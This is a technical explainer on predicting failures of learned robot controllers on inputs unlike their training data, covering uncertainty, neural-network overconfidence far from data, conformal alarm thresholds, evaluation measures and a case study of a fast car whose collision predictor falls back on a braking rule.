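# Predicting failures of learned robot controllers far from their training data

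## What a failure predictor does and what counts as far from its training data

A robot's failure predictor estimates the probability that the robot will soon fall, collide or fail its task. It runs alongside the robot's controller. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a safer fallback behaviour takes over, such as braking or standing still and balancing. Both the controller and the predictor usually learn from recorded data, and a learned model can make large errors on inputs unlike any in that data. A good predictor would estimate a higher probability of failure for such inputs, since nobody has evidence that the robot can handle them.

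A robot that learned to walk over thousands of trials on dry floors might later step onto ice. The predictor must still return a number, even though none of the trials included ice.

### Policy, failure and failure probability

The policy, or controller, is the learned function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. What it senses is the state s: joint angles, body tilt, perhaps a camera image. What it does is the action a, for instance a set of target positions for the motors. Failure is whatever event the engineers choose to count, such as the torso touching the ground. The failure probability over a horizon of H time steps is then

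F_H(s, a) = P(a failure occurs within the next H steps, given that the robot is in state s, takes action a and follows its policy afterwards).

The formula includes the action because the same state can lead to different outcomes depending on what the robot does. A robot with one foot on ice may stay upright after a short, flat step but fall after a hard push-off. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applies this observation to robot arms, with a monitor that takes the current camera image and a proposed sequence of actions and scores the risk before the arm moves.

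The horizon matters because a robot can still be upright when a fall has become unavoidable. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes "irrecoverable" states, which are safe now but lead to failure whatever the robot does next. A drone that checks only the next time step will fly straight at a tree until it can no longer avoid it. Similarly, a predictor with H = 1 would report almost no risk for most of the robot's slide across the ice.

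To train such a predictor, someone has to label past moments as dangerous or not. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, study OpenVLA, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. When they evaluate their monitors, they count every step within 15 steps of a logged failure as positive. Liu and colleagues know only whether a whole run succeeded, so they give each failed run a target that rises evenly from 0 at its start to 1 at its end. Their predictor's output is a risk score rather than a probability in the sense of F_H, because the target starts at 0 even for a run that was hopeless from its first step.

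Many systems don't estimate the probability of a future failure. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) builds a detector that takes the run so far as input and outputs either "ok" or "failure". Agia notes that it catches failures as they occur rather than before.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, or about to fail

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the predictor is unsure of its answer, and whether the robot will fail. On ice, the answer to all three may be yes, but the answers often differ in other situations.

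An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and one like it is in-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that OOD has no generally accepted precise definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show why with an image classifier whose accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as they brighten its test images in steps. The data don't determine at which step the images become OOD, so someone has to choose a threshold.

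Unfamiliarity also depends on the sensors. At touchdown, a robot that senses only its joints and its tilt may get the same readings on ice as on a dry floor, in which case no test of the readings alone can raise an alarm until the foot slips. Sinha and colleagues call this concept shift: the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a drone whose vision model learned from daytime images flies at night. Sinha and colleagues say that methods for measuring a model's uncertainty on OOD inputs generally apply only to covariate shifts.

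Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for the two-legged robot Cassie on one set of simulated physics, then tested them under ten altered sets with different masses, joint damping and balance. The controllers fell within two seconds on average under four of the ten sets, but walked for more than 40 seconds under five others. Mahato and Ren shifted the colours of OpenVLA's camera images and saw no failures in 100 episodes.

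A detector that treats anything unfamiliar as a failure raises false alarms when the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. Agia tested a box-closing policy on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and it succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared each observation with stored successful runs flagged every run, including the successful ones.

A controller can also fail on familiar inputs. Given unaltered images, OpenVLA failed 43 of Mahato and Ren's 100 episodes. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which always correctly identified whether an image came from outside the training distribution, and measured how many of an image classifier's mistakes it would catch. In most of their tests, it missed more than 7% of them. Those were mistakes on single images, and in a robot, a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Sinha and colleagues give the example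 of a delivery drone, for which overlooking a distant bird matters less than overlooking a nearby tree.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors similarly. One kind checks whether the system is within the operating conditions its designers specified ("indoor floors only"), another looks for inputs unlike the training data, and a third looks for inputs on which the model will make an error. A robot on a wet indoor floor could pass the first check and still slip.

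### Uncertainty from lack of data

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a translation question. Someone guessing whether the coin will land heads or tails is unsure because of chance. Someone guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but could find out from a dictionary.

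A single failure probability hides this difference. Suppose a predictor returns 30% for a robot running on a dry floor, based on thousands of recorded runs. It might also return 30% on ice, without any data to support it. More data would barely change the dry-floor figure but could change the ice figure to any value.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises the split between the two kinds of uncertainty as too simple for machine learning and notes that researchers use the terms inconsistently. In measurements discussed in *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. The label on an uncertainty score is therefore weak evidence that the score rises where data is missing, so this needs to be tested on each robot.

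### Models that keep their data and models that do not

A memory-based (nonparametric) model keeps its training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with them. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that scores how close two inputs are, near 1 for neighbours and near 0 for distant points. A simple version for failure prediction is

estimate = (Σ kᵢyᵢ + m·p₀) / (Σ kᵢ + m),

where kᵢ is the kernel score between the new input and stored example i, and yᵢ is 1 if that example ended in failure and 0 if not. The number p₀ is a prior, the answer the model gives when it has no data, and m sets how many examples the prior counts for.

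With p₀ = 50% and m = 2, a robot on a dry floor that has 200 close neighbours in its data, four of which ended in a fall, gets an estimate of (4 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 2.5%. On ice, the kernel scores add up to only 0.1, with no falls among them, and the estimate is (0 + 1)/(0.1 + 2), or about 48%. Keeping the training data lets the model detect that it has almost no neighbours on ice, but the high estimate there comes from the prior. With a prior of 1%, the same formula gives about 1% on ice, which is lower than the 2% it gives on the dry floor.

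The kernel also has to measure the right kind of similarity. Distances between raw camera images mean little, so designers often compare learned features instead, as Sinha and colleagues note. If those features don't capture how slippery a surface is, ice counts as close to dry floor.

A standard (parametric) network compresses its training data into fixed weights and does not use the data afterwards. It therefore has no count of nearby training examples that would fall when an input is far from the training data, and it can make wrong predictions with high confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

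"Memory" has another meaning in robotics. Siekmann and colleagues use "memory-based" for controllers that are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of recent sensor readings from one time step to the next. That summary may reflect, for example, that the last few steps were slippery. The network keeps no training examples, so here it counts as a standard network.

### Ways to raise the estimate

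Designers have several ways to make predicted failure go up for unfamiliar inputs:

- They can let the estimate fall back on a prior as the data thins out, as in the formula above.
- They can add an uncertainty penalty, usually by training several networks on the same task (an ensemble) and raising the predicted risk where the networks disagree.
- They can train pessimistically, so that the training procedure itself pushes up predicted failure for actions that the data does not contain.
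- They can count unfamiliar states as failures, which teaches the predictor to warn about any path that leads into them.
- They can leave the failure estimate alone and run a separate novelty alarm beside it.

All of these can be too cautious. Kang limited how far a simulated one-legged hopping robot could stray from its training data. The robot fell over when the limit was too loose and stood still when it was too tight.

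### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from held-out examples so that a chosen error rate holds for new examples of the same kind. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the threshold as the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting up from the smallest, where n is the number of scores, α is the target error rate, and the brackets mean "round up". If an engineer records the highest risk score in each of 99 successful walks on dry floors and accepts false alarms in at most 5% of successful walks, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95.

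If the next successful walk is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only places 96 to 100 lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100. That chance is the same for any score, even a useless one that won't catch many falls.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 walks the engineer might have recorded. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Small sets also limit how low the target can go. Agia had ten successful runs for a test on a real robot, and with ten runs no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

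It also matters that the engineer took one score per walk. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for single time steps. In episodes with unaltered images, their best monitor had a warning active for only 2.63% of the steps but gave 3.32 separate warnings per episode.

A threshold set from successful runs limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed falls. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead calibrates on dangerous situations, which limits the share that pass without a warning. With N recorded failures, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes the same limit for an alarm that compares new states with stored ones.

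Either way, the guarantee requires the new runs to resemble the calibration runs. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, which Luo and colleagues explain as having no reason to think any ordering of the old and new examples is more likely than another. This condition fails if the robot walks on ice after 99 calibration walks on dry floors. The 5% figure is then no longer guaranteed, and the robot might raise an alarm on every walk it would have survived, or on none of the walks that end in a fall.

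### Measuring a predictor

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 walks and falls in 50 of them. Its predictor raises an alarm in 45 of those 50 walks and in 95 of the 950 safe ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe walks with an alarm | 95/950 = 10% |
| Missed-failure rate | Share of falls without an alarm | 5/50 = 10% |
| Recall | Share of falls with an alarm | 45/50 = 90% |
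| Precision | Share of alarms that a fall follows | 45/140 = 32% |

Both error rates are 10%, but two in three alarms are false because falls are rare. Guérin and colleagues treat low recall as a safety problem and low precision as an availability problem, since false alarms keep stopping the robot unnecessarily. An alarm that is always on has perfect recall without predicting anything, so Luo and colleagues dismiss it as trivial.

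These counts assume that the alarm does not change what the robot does. Once a fallback stops the robot, nobody can see whether it would have fallen. Luo and colleagues therefore define an unsafe situation by what would happen without a warning. Showing that alarms prevented failures requires comparing those runs with runs that had the fallback off.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still warn often. The monitor with 3.32 warnings per episode had an AUROC of 0.972, measured on failed runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image.

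A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match how often failures happen, so that about 20% of the moments to which it gives a 20% chance of failure lead to failure. A predictor that gives 5% for every walk in the example is perfectly calibrated on average, even though it gives the same probability on ice as on carpet.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it predicts. It has to be longer than the time the fallback needs, which may be a fraction of a second for a robot that is already sliding. Liu and colleagues report a related figure, how far into a failed run the first alarm comes, as a fraction of the run's length, with missed failures counted as 1. In one of their tests with OpenVLA, adding the prediction from proposed actions to a monitor that used only the current image lowered this figure from 0.45 to 0.33. Early alarms are easy to produce if accuracy does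 not matter. In another of their tests, the detector with the earliest alarms, at 0.16, had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm) of 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

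## What standard neural networks predict far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain of its answer when the input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images and text become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards the single answer that would minimise training error if the network had to give it for every input.

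Neither pattern makes a failure predictor err toward predicting failure. On ice, a predictor that follows the first pattern might give a 0.01% chance of failure. One that follows the second would give roughly the share of failures in its training data, which is usually small.

### Why confidence grows with distance

The theorem concerns ReLU networks, which alternate between weighted sums and the function max(0, t). That function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so for any given input, each unit of the network is either on or off. While no unit switches, the whole network reduces to one linear formula,

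f(x) = Vx + a,

where x is the input, f(x) lists one score per class, and V and a are a fixed matrix and vector. When a unit switches, a different V and a apply. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line, from region to region. The regions are convex, so the input cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the score for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of V for that class. The lead of the class with the largest vₖ·x therefore grows linearly with α. The softmax function assigns probabilities in proportion to the exponentials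 of the scores, so the probability of that class approaches 100%.

The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues expect of almost any normally trained network. It also does not cover the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest score.

A failure predictor has two classes, so the failure probability depends only on z, the score for "failure" minus the score for "safe", and equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose z is −3.9 at the edge of the training data, which gives a failure probability of 2%. If z falls by 0.5 for each further unit of distance, the probability is about 0.014% after 10 units. If z rises by 0.5 instead, the probability is 75% after 10 units and 99.8% after 20. The theorem guarantees near-certainty in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether the predictor will be nearly certain of failure or of safety.

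To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on four image datasets and multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifiers' confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other three. They also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including noise altered to provoke confident answers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, this raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 but did not remove the effect. The network's average confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on pictures of house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on photos from a related dataset with other classes.

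The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover pixel values, which have a fixed range, or joint angles, which are limited by mechanical stops. High confidence can still occur within such limits. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values, the four ordinary networks had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

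The proof also covers only ReLU and its close variants, while many newer networks use GELU, a smoother function. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides of the training data, even though GELU itself grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang and colleagues call the best constant guess the optimal constant solution and define it as

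c* = the constant c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Under squared error, c* is the average label. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data.

They looked for drift on eight datasets. Some of the changes to the data were artificial, such as noise added to CIFAR-10 photos or blur added to faces whose age the network had to estimate. The natural changes were sketches in place of photos, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users.

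Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training set. They used the classifier's average confidence on the test set as the score, which runs from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). They then measured how far the main network's predictions lay from c*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for predicted distributions and squared error for predicted rewards. Predictions generally lay closer to c* on less familiar test sets, across image and text networks and three loss functions. Kang and colleagues note that a test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high unfamiliarity score, even though the network might handle it well.

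Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how features shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's features by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. Features of training inputs lie mostly in the few directions to which the matrix responds strongly. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink, and they shrink further in later layers. The biases then determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what a trained network would output if the features in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to c*.

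They also found exceptions. Digits altered to mislead a classifier produced larger features than normal digits, and predictions further from c*. Blurring the faces moved the age estimates towards the constant, but scattering noisy pixels over them moved the estimates away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, a failure predictor's estimate might wrongly fall below the constant if an unfamiliar scene exaggerated some feature that usually accompanies safe driving or walking.

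### How both findings can hold

The linear formula allows for both patterns. A failure predictor's score can be written as z = w·x + b, where b is roughly the score when the input contributes nothing. The unfamiliar images in Kang and colleagues' experiments have ordinary pixel values but unusual content, so w·x shrinks and b dominates. In the theorem, x itself grows, and even a small w·x outweighs b once α is large enough. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis also limits the size of the inputs, which the theorem does not.

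Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could be either less or more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Its average confidence was 94.9% on familiar test photos and 80.0% on house numbers, a short move toward 10%, the constant guess for ten equally common classes. Its confidence reached 99.9% on scaled noise.

Which pattern a robot's predictor follows probably depends on its sensors. A camera in an unfamiliar corridor still produces pixel values in the usual range, as in the drift experiments. A hard shove can produce joint speeds several times higher than any in the training data, which is closer to the scaling in the theorem. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, so a predictor that receives only a few joint and tilt readings may not drift towards the constant.

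### Value functions in control

A value function is a network that estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines what such networks predict for actions outside the recorded data. In recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the average action was 62% of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest predicted value averaged 95%. On three other tasks, the recorded actions averaged 81% to 84% and those with the highest predicted value averaged 98% or 99%. The paper attributes this to ReLU networks extending the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. Where predicted value rises towards the edge, the most extreme action gets the highest predicted value.

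A failure predictor that takes the action as an input could go wrong in the same way. If its predicted risk falls as the steps in its training data get longer, it would assign the lowest risk to a step longer than any the robot has tried.

One proposed remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. A bounded failure score can still be overconfident, because it can level off at a value that means a 0.1% chance of failure. In the tests on recorded actions, layer normalisation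 barely helped, and the highest-valued actions of the hopping robot still averaged 94% of the maximum size.

The errors can go in either direction. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a value network only on short-range targets in a simulated point-mass task. Its predictions were too optimistic with one method of collecting data and too conservative with another.

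### The share of failures in the training data

Suppose an engineer trains a failure predictor with cross-entropy loss on 10,000 recorded moments, 200 of which led to a failure. For a constant prediction p, the average loss is

−0.02 ln p − 0.98 ln(1 − p).

The average loss for a constant prediction p is lowest where 0.02/p = 0.98/(1 − p), which gives p = 2%. The loss there is 0.098, compared with 0.693 for a constant prediction of 50%. A predictor that drifts all the way to the best constant therefore returns 2% on ice, and an alarm with a threshold of 10% does not go off. Drift could also prevent a correct alarm. When a robot is about to trip, the predictor might estimate 40% from a clear image but close to 2% from a badly blurred one.

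If 5,000 of the 10,000 moments had led to a failure, the best constant prediction would be 50%, and the same drift would trigger the alarm. Both figures are inferences from experiments on images and text. Kang and colleagues did not test robots, and they left common control-learning methods, such as imitation learning and Q-learning, to future work.

The engineer could reach 50% without recording more failures by training on each failure 49 times as often as on each safe moment. This also raises the estimates for familiar situations. A well-fitted network would then return 49r/(49r + 1 − r) where the true risk is r, which is 50% for a true risk of 2% and about 84% for 10%. An engineer who wants alarms only above a true risk of 10% has to move the threshold to about 84%, so the drifted estimate of 50% still raises no alarm. Rebalancing helps only if the threshold stays below the best constant,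 and then every familiar situation with an above-average risk raises an alarm too.

Kang and colleagues showed how the penalties for errors can justify such a low threshold. In a test on CIFAR-10, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. For a network that predicts the reward of each option, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added more noise to the photos, this network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training data.

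A robot could compare continuing with braking in the same way. Suppose continuing safely earns 1 point, a failure loses 100, and braking earns 0. If 2% of the data are failures, the average reward for continuing is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so a robot whose network's predictions drift to the average would brake. If a failure loses only 20 points, the average is +0.58 and the robot would continue.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a failure predictor for a simulated four-legged robot. They store safe and unsafe moments separately and draw a fixed proportion of each training batch from each store. They do this because failures become rare as the robot's policy improves, and a predictor trained almost entirely on safe moments would miss more of them. The best constant prediction depends on this proportion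 and on a rule that gives unsafe moments less weight the further away the fall is. If half of each batch were unsafe, with an average weight of 0.8, the best constant would be a failure probability of 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Other terms in their loss could also change it.

Ju and colleagues trained the predictor on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. They report that its safety estimate dropped before failures, but the evidence is mostly qualitative, including a plot of one representative run. The estimate comes from the more pessimistic members of an ensemble, because they consider a single classifier prone to overconfidence under such changes. The test therefore can't show whether a single network's output would have drifted towards the constant. Among the prediction horizons they tested, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, while 50 steps tended to make the predictor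 too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

Designers can also choose the default answer. *XQCfD* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that starts from recorded demonstrations, uses features that make the policy revert to choosing uniformly among actions when it is far from those demonstrations. In a memory-based failure predictor, the prior p₀ sets the default answer.

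## A car whose collision predictor falls back on a braking rule

Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, built a memory-based collision predictor for a small radio-controlled car. When the predictor has no nearby training examples, it assigns a collision probability of zero to any action that leaves the car room to stop and a higher probability to any other action.

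The car has to reach a goal in an unfamiliar building as quickly as possible. It carries a laser scanner and builds a map as it drives, so the space behind a corner stays unknown until the car gets there. A conventional planner treats unknown space as a possible obstacle and makes sure the car can always stop within the free space it can see. In one example, this planner slowed from 4 m/s to 1 m/s before a blind corner, while the planner with the learned predictor took the corner at 6 m/s.

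Richter, Ware and Roy had already replaced the stopping rule with a learned collision probability in *High-speed autonomous navigation of unknown environments using learned probabilities of collision* (2014). Their car reached 4 m/s indoors, swung wide around blind corners, and slowed near the edge of the known map. The 2015 version restored the stopping rule only for situations unlike the training data.

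### What the planner minimises

The car chooses from a fixed library of manoeuvres, each 2 m long, and keeps replanning as new scans arrive. It takes the action with the lowest

cost = Jₐ + h + J_c · f_c,

where Jₐ is the duration of the action, h is the estimated time from its end to the goal, f_c is the predicted probability of a later collision, and J_c is the penalty for a collision, in the same units as time. To estimate h, the planner searches for the shortest route on the map, treats unknown space as free and assumes that the car keeps its speed. Since h is so optimistic, only the collision term discourages the car from rushing into unknown space.

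Suppose a fast action would get the car to the goal in 2.0 seconds and a slow one in 2.3 seconds. The car adds to each time a penalty of 0.5 multiplied by the predicted collision probability, then takes the action with the lower total. If the probabilities are 6% and 2%, the totals are 2.03 and 2.31, and the car takes the fast action. If they are 78% and 0%, the totals are 2.39 and 2.30, and it takes the slow one. Richter and colleagues chose small penalties like this one to get aggressive driving.

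The predictor receives four hand-made features of the situation and the action:

- the smallest distance between the car's path and a known obstacle
- the average distance to an obstacle or to the edge of the known map, within a 60° cone ahead
- the length of the free straight path ahead
- the speed at the end of the action

Richter and colleagues assume that these four numbers determine the collision probability in every building. Examples from one building are then valid in any other building that produces similar numbers. The assumption fails under a concept shift, such as a wet floor that lengthens the braking distance without changing any of the four numbers.

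### Labels from simulated driving

All the training examples come from a simulator. It places the car at a random position and speed in a training map, generates the laser scan that the car would receive there, and picks a random action that avoids the visible obstacles. A second planner, which has access to the whole map, then searches for three further actions (6 m of driving) that avoid a collision. The example gets the label 0 if the planner finds them and 1 if it doesn't. For example, the label is 1 when the car enters a hidden hairpin turn on the inside at about 8 m/s, because it can't turn sharply enough.

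The label therefore marks states from which a collision is unavoidable. This is slightly more optimistic than the failure probability F_H defined earlier, which assumes that the robot keeps following its own policy. If there is only one escape route and the car's planner misses it, the car crashes from a state labeled "safe".

### Mixing stored examples with prior counts

The prediction formula comes from *Nonparametric Bayesian inference on multivariate exponential families* (Vega-Brown, Doniec and Roy, 2014). Each stored example counts as a fraction of an observation, equal to its kernel score. For instance, an example with a score of 0.3 that ended in a collision counts as 0.3 of a collision.

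Let θ be the unknown collision probability for the new input. Each stored example contributes the factor p(yᵢ | θ) raised to the power kᵢ, where yᵢ is its label and kᵢ its kernel score. If the prior for θ is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the result is another beta distribution, with parameters α + Σkᵢyᵢ and β + Σkᵢ(1 − yᵢ). Its mean is the predicted collision probability:

f_c = (α + Σ kᵢyᵢ) / (α + β + Σ kᵢ).

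This is the memory-based formula from earlier, with α = m·p₀ and β = m·(1 − p₀). α and β are called pseudo-counts because they act like counts of imaginary collisions and safe outcomes. The sum Σkᵢ is the effective number of neighbours.

If α = 4 and β = 1, the prior probability of a collision is 80%. With 100 effective neighbours, two of which ended in a collision, the predicted probability is 6/105, or about 6%. With 0.1 effective neighbours and no collisions among them, it is 4/5.1, or about 78%.

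Richter and colleagues set the sum of the pseudo-counts, α + β, to 5. With 50,000 stored examples, the effective number of neighbours was usually 100 or more in maps like the training map, but far below 1 in fundamentally different places, such as a forest after training in an office building. The exact value of 5 barely affected the results, because the effective number of neighbours was either much larger or much smaller.

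The braking rule sets the ratio of α to β. If the car has enough free space to stop, α is 0 and the prior probability of collision is 0%. If not, α is positive, as in the example with α = 4. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from 4 m/s and 8 m from 8 m/s. With 5 m of free path ahead and no relevant data, the predictor would give the slower action a 0% chance of collision and the faster one 80%.

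Richter and colleagues note that the planner then behaves much like the conventional one if J_c is large enough. In the two-action example, the fast action saves 0.3 seconds, so with a prior of 80% the car avoids it only if J_c exceeds 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

The effective number of neighbours is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because 50,000 distant examples with a kernel score of 0.002 each give the same count as 100 exact matches. Richter and colleagues limit this problem by using a kernel that falls to exactly zero beyond a certain distance. Near-duplicates also inflate the count, because Vega-Brown and colleagues' model treats the stored examples as independent evidence.

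### Results in hallways and forests

Richter and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations in 25 random hallway maps, using training data from a separate hallway map of the same type. They compared a predictor that used both the data and the prior with one that used only the data and one that used only the prior. When the collision penalty was very low, the car crashed in every run with all three predictors. When the penalty was above 0.25, the car always reached the goal.

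At 0.25, the car drove about 80% faster than the conventional planner, whether it used the data with or without the prior. It exceeded the stopping-distance limit by 5.75 m on average. The hallways were generally safe at that speed, so most alarms based on the braking rule would have been false.

The prior made a large difference when the hallway led into a forest. The predictor had examples from hallways but none from forests. At a penalty of 0.5, the car reached the goal on all 25 random maps with the prior, but on only 3 (12%) without it. The two versions differed only in the prior, so this is direct evidence that the added caution prevented crashes.

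The tests on the real car also used training data from simulated hallways. In single runs along a narrow path with sharp turns through a laboratory, the conventional planner often braked to about 1 m/s and took 23.7 seconds. The learned planner rounded most corners at up to about 3 m/s and took 11.5 seconds.

In another run, the car drove through a university building with both hallways and large open areas. The effective number of neighbours was about 100 in the hallways and dropped to zero in the open areas, where the car relied on the prior and did not crash. The run shows that a real building can contain both familiar and unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence for the prior than the forest test, because there was no matching run without the prior, and the car might have crossed the open areas safely without it.

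### Why the car sped up without the prior

The version "without" a prior had tiny pseudo-counts, α = β = 0.0005, to avoid dividing zero by zero. In the forest, where there were no neighbours, it predicted a 0.0005/0.001 = 50% chance of collision for every action, far above the few percent typical in a hallway. The predicted chance of failure was correctly higher in an unfamiliar place, but the car accelerated to full speed and crashed.

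This follows from the cost formula. With a penalty J_c of 0.5, a collision probability of 50% adds 0.25 to the cost of every action. The fast action from the earlier example then costs 2.25 and the slow one 2.55, so the car takes the fast one. If J_c is 1,000, the costs are 502.0 and 502.3, and the car still takes the fast action. A more pessimistic default doesn't help either, because a probability of 99% for every action would also add the same amount to every cost.

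A predicted collision probability that rises equally for every action can still be useful if the predictor triggers a separate fallback. An alarm set at 10% would have gone off at 50% and stopped the car. But a planner that uses the predictor to choose between actions can only choose well if the safer actions get a lower probability. A standard network whose output drifts towards a constant, as described earlier, would also make it hard for this planner to tell which actions are safer.

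### Other memory-based models without nearby data

Without any pseudo-counts, the formula becomes a normalised kernel average, also called the Nadaraya–Watson estimate:

estimate = Σ kᵢyᵢ / Σ kᵢ.

Dividing by Σkᵢ removes the information about how close the neighbours are. Suppose the kernel is Gaussian, k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance, and the model has stored one safe example and one collision. If the safe example is at distance 1 and the collision at distance 2, the estimated collision probability is 18%. If the input moves away, the estimate falls to about 0.003% at distances 10 and 11, and to about one in a billion at distances 20 and 21.

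The farther an input is from the training data, therefore, the more confidently this average returns the label of the nearest example. The kernel scores are almost zero there, but only their ratio affects the result. So a memory-based model can become as overconfident as the ReLU classifiers in the previous section, even though it still has all its training examples.

A Gaussian-process classifier also compares new inputs with stored ones. It assumes that every input has a hidden score, that nearby inputs have similar scores, and that a fixed function converts the score into a probability. With the usual kernels, the score returns to its prior as distance from the data grows. If the prior mean is zero, the predicted probability is then 50% for every action, so the planner could not rank them. The hidden score also becomes more uncertain, but the cost formula uses only the probability.

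| Model | Prediction far from the data | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised Gaussian-kernel average | The label of the nearest example | Depends on that example |
| Kernel formula with tiny, equal pseudo-counts | 50% for every action | Takes the fastest action |
| Gaussian-process classifier with zero prior mean | 50% for every action | Takes the fastest action |
| Kernel formula with the braking rule as prior | 0% if the car can stop, higher if not | Keeps room to stop, if the penalty is large enough |

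A designer could also use the braking rule as the prior mean of a Gaussian process. Richter and colleagues chose the kernel formula instead because Gaussian process classification requires approximations that would probably be too slow for the moving car.

Vega-Brown and colleagues warn that their method can't continue trends beyond the data, and that any model may do very badly there if its prior is wrong. The braking rule is a good prior for predicting collisions with walls and trees, because the engineers know how the car brakes. It would not help with hazards that stopping doesn't avoid, such as a vehicle approaching from behind.

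### Whether the car still has room to stop

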